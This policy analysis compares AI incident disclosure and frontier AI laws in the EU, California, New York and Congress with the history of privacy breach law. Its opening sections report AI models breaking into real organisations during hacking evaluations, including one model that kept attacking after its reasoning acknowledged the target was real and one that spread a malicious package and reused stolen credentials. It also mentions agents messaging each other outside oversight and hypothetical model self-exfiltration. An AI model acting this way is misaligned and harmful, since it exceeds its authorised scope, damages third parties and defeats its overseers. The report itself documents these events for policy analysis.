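Anthropic started checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs and within a day found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, told the three organisations on July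 27 (it could not reach one of them at first) and published its account on July 30.

It found a fourth case in August. In date order, as far as Anthropic has given dates, the incidents were:

- **January:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.
- **April or later:** Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after its own reasoning had acknowledged that the company was real.
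- **April or later:** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- **April or later:** An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the review. The review began only because a competitor, OpenAI, had disclosed a breach. ABC News reports that several other AI companies made similar disclosures in the following weeks. In the same way, ChoicePoint's notices in 2005 led other states to look for a problem they had not been able to see.

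Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

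Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The same trade-off between speed and thoroughness applies to breach notices, such as ChoicePoint's, whose first count of victims was too low. Under a rule that required only one early report, the record would have included the July explanation but not the correction.

### How long disclosure took

Delays in the table run from the event to the first public account. The last row is the theft of California state workers' data, which helped bring about the first breach notification law.

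| Incident | Happened | Organisation knew | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From July 11, 2026 | July 19–20 (OpenAI) | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| Messages between agents inside OpenAI | From May 12, 2026 | Late May (one team) | August 26, in OpenAI's report | 15 weeks |
| German wiki | By June 2026 | Possibly by June | September 4, by outside researchers | At least 9 weeks |
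| Education Department website | June 17, 2026 | No date given | September 25, by Transluce | 100 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April 2026 at the earliest | July 23–24 | July 30 | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | After August 31 | At least 7 months |
| Teale Data Center, California | April 5, 2002 | May 7 | May 21 | 46 days |

Most of these delays were longer than California's in 2002, mainly because the AI companies were slow to recognise what the agents had done, although they had the records all along. Anthropic published its first three cases about a week after finding them, and OpenAI took two days after its July alarm, compared with two weeks for California. The wiki case is the exception, if OpenAI did know by June.

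This comparison makes the AI companies look better than it should, because it includes only incidents that became public. Before 2003, most organisations that detected a breach never reported it, so delays measured only from reported breaches leave out the typical case. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of AI incidents is still hidden.

Outsiders can now find some of the evidence themselves, an advantage they lacked in 2002. A thief who copied a customer database left traces only on the victim's computers, but OpenAI's agents left messages and requests on public websites and in web archives, where researchers with no special access could find them. As developers isolate their tests better, such evidence may remain only in company logs. Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that investigated the Hugging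 Face attack, data from only one week. He also noted that OpenAI had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". Anthropic has agreed to give METR much broader access, including to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Breach notification laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. Hugging Face might therefore have to tell its users about the breach, but those laws would not require OpenAI to disclose that its agent was the intruder.

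### The state lawsuits over chatbots

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. The main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence or did not discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

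The suits allege consumer harm, and the states' argument resembles the FTC's in its privacy deception cases. They show that officials can act on AI without a new statute when there are identifiable victims. They probably do little to prevent a loss of control, because a company could settle all of them by changing how its chatbot talks to users, without changing its internal tests.

### AI-assisted attacks and Japan's breach reports

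Attacks by people using AI also increased in the autumn. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in them since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found the methods faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and it thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. Newsweek reported that on December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

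Some of the best numbers on AI incidents come from privacy law. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. These figures exist because organisations in Japan report breaches to a regulator that can count them.

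The count is better evidence of breaches than of AI use. Many of the October cases are thought to involve AI, but an organisation can usually detect a break-in more easily than it can tell whether the intruder used a model. One flaw in widely used software can also produce hundreds of reports at once. Still, no comparable public count exists for incidents that begin inside an AI developer.

### Whether any incident was a trigger

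An incident should count as a trigger only if officials acted soon afterwards and because of it, rather than finishing something already under way. Several official actions came soon enough after an incident that it may have triggered them.

California came closest to passing a law because of an AI incident. On September 9, seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for outside evaluation and audits of AI systems. But the legislature had been considering SB 813 since 2025, and CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* shows that the bill was already advancing when METR published its findings in late August. California governors also normally sign end-of-session bills in September. OpenAI supported both bills as part of a group of four, some of which it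 had earlier declined to endorse. It cited "the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The incidents did not start the bills, but they may have weakened opposition to them, as the Teale theft did for an earlier bill in 2002.

The FTC probably opened its inquiry because of what AI agents had done. The inquiry became public about ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and CBS News tied the subpoenas to safety incidents. The FTC used powers it already had, and so far it has demanded information but imposed no duties.

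The White House moved quickly too. Trump and the companies signed the September accord four days after OpenAI disclosed the activity on government websites, and the task force's later instruction to report rogue behaviour is clearly a response to such incidents. Neither the accord nor the instruction carries a penalty. In the same month, the government was expanding its business with OpenAI. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a 27-month agreement for ChatGPT at a 50% discount the day after Blumenthal sent his letter. GSA described the deal as a step towards integrating AI into agency operations.

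Congress had passed nothing by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. California had a signed law about four months after the Teale notices. Blumenthal used the incidents to argue for mandatory independent audits, but he was already sponsoring a bill that would require them. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations and new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Their party had just won an election in which a backlash against AI featured prominently, so the incidents were not the only reason for the promises.

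Republicans at the hearing wanted to use existing law. Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where current statutes fall short and doubted that a rule taking two or three years to write would still fit the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that people had designed the tests, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so the law could hold them to reasonable care. The Anthropic cases partly support his argument, since closing the internet connection would have prevented all four.

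The main federal anti-hacking statute, the law most people would turn to, is hard to apply to these incidents. It requires intent to enter a computer without authorisation, Johnson notes, and in many cases nobody asked the agent to do so. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested amending the statute to make developers criminally liable. The gap is narrow, much like the missing duty to notify victims in 2002, and a short bill could close it, but by early December the amendment was still only a suggestion.

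By then, the rise in AI-assisted attacks had produced warnings and advice, but it was only about three months old. It also may not lead governments to put new duties on the developers whose models the attackers use. The British agency believes ordinary security measures would stop nearly all the attacks, and if it is right, the obvious response is to make hospitals, utilities and companies adopt those measures.

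## Binding AI laws passed or proposed without a catastrophe

The European Union, California and New York had already passed laws for frontier developers when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. None of these laws followed an AI catastrophe. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December, but its members had published three bills that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model.

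### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI mainly by how people used it, with strict duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Some harm of this kind had already occurred in the Netherlands, where tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

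The rules for frontier developers came later and had a different cause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to modify the act to cover generative models. A very popular product prompted the change, though it had not caused a disaster.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

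The EU has delayed a different part of the act, the rules on high-risk uses. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

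### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The next round of state bills emphasized transparency and left out developer liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

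Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had pointed out that it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

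- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

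SB 53 fixes two weaknesses in the FTC's enforcement of privacy promises. It requires a plan, so a developer cannot reduce its legal exposure by promising nothing. The state can also fine a company the first time it breaks its plan, whereas the FTC usually had to wait for a second failure. But the developer still writes the plan, so a cautious company takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan.

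The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer must report mainly when its model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not clearly qualify. California's 2002 breach law was much broader in this respect, because it required a company to notify people when an intruder took their data, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

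### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably stronger than the version that will take effect. The June bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Industry groups campaigned against the RAISE Act. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the American Innovators Network signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Its Google ads about the bill cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times.

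Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they did so early in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releases, brought most of the text close to California's, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

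The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline could matter. Anthropic published its account of three break-ins about a week after finding them. A report to the state at that pace would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have done much about Anthropic's fourth case, which went unnoticed from January to August.

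*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. All three laws rely on published safety plans and incident reports.

No disaster prompted the state AI laws or the 1998 children's privacy law, and they all passed for some of the same reasons. The AI laws cover only a few large companies, several of which had already published safety plans voluntarily, so complying cost little. The stronger provisions in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have cost developers more, and they did not become law.

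### The fight over state laws

The developers' allies in Washington then tried to stop the states. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. President Trump pursued the same goal in an executive order that December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill to preempt state laws.

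An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Congress was not ready to override state AI laws. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, members agreed that month on narrower AI measures, such as rules for military use, but disputes over preemption divided the parties even on children's online safety.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would for three years have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use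 AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards instead.

In return, the states would have got a tougher version of their own rules. The draft used California's $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but set fines of up to $1 million per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

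Safety groups objected anyway. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. He complained that the draft would have turned a minimum standard into a maximum, when states had often acted while Congress stalled. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

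The privacy record gives Carson's argument some support. States provide nearly all of Americans' general privacy protection, and a weak federal law in 2005 could have cut short the spread of breach notification laws. But the case for a single standard is stronger for frontier AI than for privacy, because a handful of companies release the same models everywhere and a dangerous model would not stay inside the state that failed to regulate it.

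Senate negotiators were still considering preemption after June. Their September draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But the three main bills of late 2026 all leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

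### Three federal bills

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on how the government would block those models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) |
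| Published | November 19, in outline | November 19 in outline, December 2 as draft text | December 3 |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| How the government controls releases | It can block a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model | A developer needs approval before any release |
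| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Approval depends on review of the model |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the reviews the Trump administration already conducts, although those are voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version, like California's law, covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The revised text adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human help, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

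Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, the center could forbid fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This would close a gap that the summer's incidents exposed, because neither deception law nor the main anti-hacking statute clearly covers a break-in that nobody ordered.

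Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other duties would begin 18 months later. If the president signed it on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, those duties would start in July 2028. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards that do not exist yet. The other two bills also depend on a regulator that has not been created.

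The emergency power matters most in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary could use it against a model that officials already knew to be dangerous, but for most of those 18 months they would lack the inspections and mandatory tests to identify one.

### How much the incidents of 2026 had to do with it

The bills' sponsors cite the summer's break-ins, but the dates suggest that the break-ins shaped the bills more than they prompted them. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Cosponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of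 the framework that he and Trahan had released in June, weeks before the break-in.

The break-in then affected what members wanted in the bill. By late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was asking for new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step after the bill's referral to committee in July.

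The SAFE AI Act came later and was more a response to the incidents. In announcing its outline, Sara Jacobs complained that developers regulate themselves even as their models escape from tests and hack other companies, and Don Beyer pointed to recent incidents and experts' warnings (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

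An earlier event may have mattered more to the White House. Bullock dates the change in Washington's discussion of AI to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities far exceeded those of earlier models. Until then, he writes, Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. A demonstration of what a model could do, without an attack, was enough to change their minds and bring about the voluntary reviews of June, but not a law.

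### Companies that ask for rules

Frontier developers also say they want regulation. In September Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring" for regulation. In early December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". This is an important difference from the privacy record, because internet companies in the late 1990s mostly argued against regulation.

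The value of the companies' support for regulation depends on which rules they accept. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and that one Transformer writer said aimed to "discourage AI regulation". In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. In November, critics as far apart as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

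Companies can have reasons to want a law even if they want a weak one. A federal statute can replace stricter state rules, and it binds competitors that might otherwise cut corners. A developer's position on the SAFE AI Act will show whether it wants a strong law better than its general statements do, because supporting the act would mean accepting government evaluators in its offices and legal liability for what its agents do.

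### The midterms and the president's signature

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so it does not show how many voters were thinking of losing control of AI and how many of their electricity bills. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, say people did not vote on AI alone, but that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption.

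Campaign money also shifted towards AI safety. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter and that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of funds.

The new majority is too small to legislate alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump promised in September never to stifle AI's growth, and his administration has spent much of its effort on AI law trying to remove state rules. A strong bill is unlikely to become law before 2029 unless he signs it or many Republicans break with him.

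Some Republicans have moved toward regulating AI. Celeste Maloy of Utah is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, and she stressed that it would leave Utah free to set its own safeguards. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the responsible House committee until January, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But Obernolte, who led the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in force, though Trahan says they are still talking. If most Republicans want preemption in exchange for their votes, AI legislation could stall over the same dispute that has held up the privacy bills.

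Democrats are not united either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special committee on AI, and incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. A similar dispute over authority, between supporters of the FDA and the FTC, killed the drug safety bill in 1936.

The current bills also have little time left. Their sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress begins in January, and the SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft.

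The states may act first. On November 18 California published a report commissioned by Newsom that recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. In 2024, by contrast, Newsom vetoed a milder bill. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, where they could try to pass similar laws.

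### What is binding in December 2026

| Law | In force for frontier developers | Largest fine | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
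| Federal bills | Not passed | None yet | Not yet |

The United States already has binding oversight of frontier AI, and it came without a catastrophe. It covers the companies that matter most, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents, and a state can fine them if they do not.

The American laws set no maximum level of risk. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has complied with SB 53, much as Facebook could comply with its 2019 order by documenting a risk and accepting it. Even a serious violation would not force a developer to stop selling its model. The EU's law goes further on both points, but the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, and an order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop the developer from using it elsewhere or inside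 its own laboratory.

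## Whether AI oversight will come before a catastrophic lapse

No American statute written for AI yet lets a government stop a dangerous model, and the privacy record offers a pessimistic argument about whether one will come in time. It has four premises:

1. Binding privacy duties came only after visible harm.
2. A particular set of conditions brought them about.
3. The same conditions hold for AI.
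4. With AI, the first harm serious enough to change the law may be a catastrophe.

If all four claims are true, strong oversight of AI will probably come too late. None of them is quite right as stated, but a weaker version of the argument still holds despite the objections.

### Who draws which lesson from the internet

Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called the decisions to rely on self-regulation for privacy "grave mistakes" in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023). He gave this speech to an advertising industry conference two months after the first AI companies made their promises to the White House. He thought self-regulation could work where an industry had clear goals, an independent body to enforce its rules and, above all, a law with an outside enforcer behind it. Advertising had all of these, but people did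 not even agree on the goals for AI. He also thought the failure to regulate privacy was contributing to a similar failure with AI, because companies that had collected personal data without real limits were now using it to build AI systems.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Congress built up a debt similar to "technical debt", programmers' term for software shortcuts that make every later change harder. Congress never passed laws suited to search engines, data brokers and social networks, they argue, and the government now has to handle AI with laws written for other industries.

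Other critics argue from what happened with social media. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, called the White House commitments a handshake agreement that profit-seeking companies would probably break. Lina Khan told ABC News in October 2026 that it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook". Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies were then starting to let outside researchers see internal data. No US law required this, so the companies could withdraw access at any time. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability.

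These critics mostly have in mind harms that build up over time, so their case for early rules would stand even if AI never caused a catastrophe. Levine's examples included surveillance, teenagers' mental health, and an 18-fold rise between 2017 and 2021 in losses to fraud that began on social media.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, draws the opposite lesson from the 1990s. He praises President Clinton's light regulation of the early internet and says Europe regulated too heavily. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said "the direct result of those decisions was that America led the world" in developing the internet. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the same view. Lawfare recounts that Cruz and former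 senator Phil Gramm opened a 2024 op-ed against President Biden's AI policy by praising Clinton's framework for online commerce, which included the principle "The private sector should lead".

Cruz has a point about growth. In *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) also partly credit the internet's expansion to light early regulation, including the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But they add that online fraud, weak security and monopolies later needed targeted rules. It is hard to say how much the lack of a privacy law contributed. The United States had more venture capital than Europe and one large domestic market, which could explain much of its lead.

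Cruz and Levine could both be right about the internet. Waiting may have both helped American companies grow and caused people to lose their privacy. Whether the same tradeoff is acceptable for AI depends on how bad the harm could get while the government waits.

### What counts as a catastrophic lapse

A failure counts as a catastrophic lapse only if its harm is very large and irreversible. Thresholds for "very large" are fairly similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with California's SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's national disaster relief plan.

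Whether a harm can be undone is harder to judge:

| Example | Catastrophic lapse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and over several years some users die | No | Each death is permanent, but officials can act between one death and the next |
| A company's coding agent puts a bug into a widely used platform, and many systems shut down for days | Usually not | Engineers can restore the systems, even if the losses reach billions |
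| A model escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down | Not if every copy is gone | The harm is serious but it ends |
| The same model leaves copies that nobody can find | Possibly | The loss of control is permanent, and the harm depends on what the copies do |
| An AI-run cyberattack cuts off power and water to a large region for weeks | Yes | Many people would die |
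| A model helps someone make and release a pandemic virus | Yes | Nobody could recall the virus |

The examples of the coding bug and the escaped model come from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which counts both as catastrophic risks. The definition above is narrower because the argument from privacy is about lost chances to act, and a disaster that engineers can repair still leaves a chance to act.

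A law passed after a deadly disaster can still be useful. An elixir killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, enough to pass California's threshold for a catastrophe, and Congress then wrote a drug safety law that protected later patients. A late AI law could be similarly useful after a lapse of that size. The argument from privacy is strongest for lapses after which no law would help much, such as a permanent loss of control over a powerful model.

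To be in time, a law must also pass before the harm is visible. If someone steals a model's weights, or a model copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach, a law passed the next day may be too late, even though nobody has been hurt yet.

US internet privacy never had a catastrophic lapse. After the Equifax breach, people could freeze their credit, and regulators could still make the company change its security. Similar failures happened repeatedly, and each gave officials another chance to respond. The privacy record is therefore good evidence of how American government treats recurring harm that people survive, but it contains no example of how officials behave when a single failure could leave no chance to correct it.

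### Whether harm has to come first

Harm clearly preceded only three of the seven completed steps towards privacy enforcement, and all three concerned stolen data. Congress protected children's data on the basis of a survey.

There are clearer exceptions in other fields. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes might spread and cause cancer. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The US government put many of the restrictions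 into guidelines, although no accident had forced scientists or officials to act.

The US government imposed binding rules on encryption without a disaster prompting them. For about two decades, it classified encryption products as munitions and reviewed strong ones before companies could export them. The National Security Agency wanted these rules because the spread of encryption would make foreign communications harder to read.

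Neither precedent is very reassuring. The Asilomar scientists were a small group with a narrow technical question. When the question became whether to edit human embryos, the consensus weakened, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, which he had created in violation of his country's rules. Other researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. A similar effort in AI has also failed. Vermeer notes that even many signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI research ignored it.

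The government largely dropped the encryption rules once businesses needed strong encryption, within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies. The rules had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weaker versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding in 2023.

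Even if rules sometimes come before harm, the pessimistic argument can rest on the weaker claim that early rules tend to be narrow, cheap for the industry or useful to a security agency, and that general rules come late whether or not anyone has been hurt. Privacy, encryption and genetic engineering all fit that claim reasonably well.

### Whether the conditions predict anything

By 2018, nearly all the conditions that seemed to help privacy rules were present for a federal privacy law, but Congress still has not passed one. Since this is the most important test of those conditions, they are a poor basis for forecasting AI oversight.

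A famous event can also get too much credit for the oversight that followed it. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support this. Congress put nuclear material under government ownership in 1946, but governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1957, and the non-proliferation treaty dates from 1968, 23 years after the bombing.

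The two most reliable predictors of a law passing quickly were that somebody had already drafted it and that its opponents would have been worse off if nothing passed.

There are already many draft AI laws, and companies are working on more. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that Congress would turn to after such an event. If they succeed, Congress might pass a law quickly, but a weak one.

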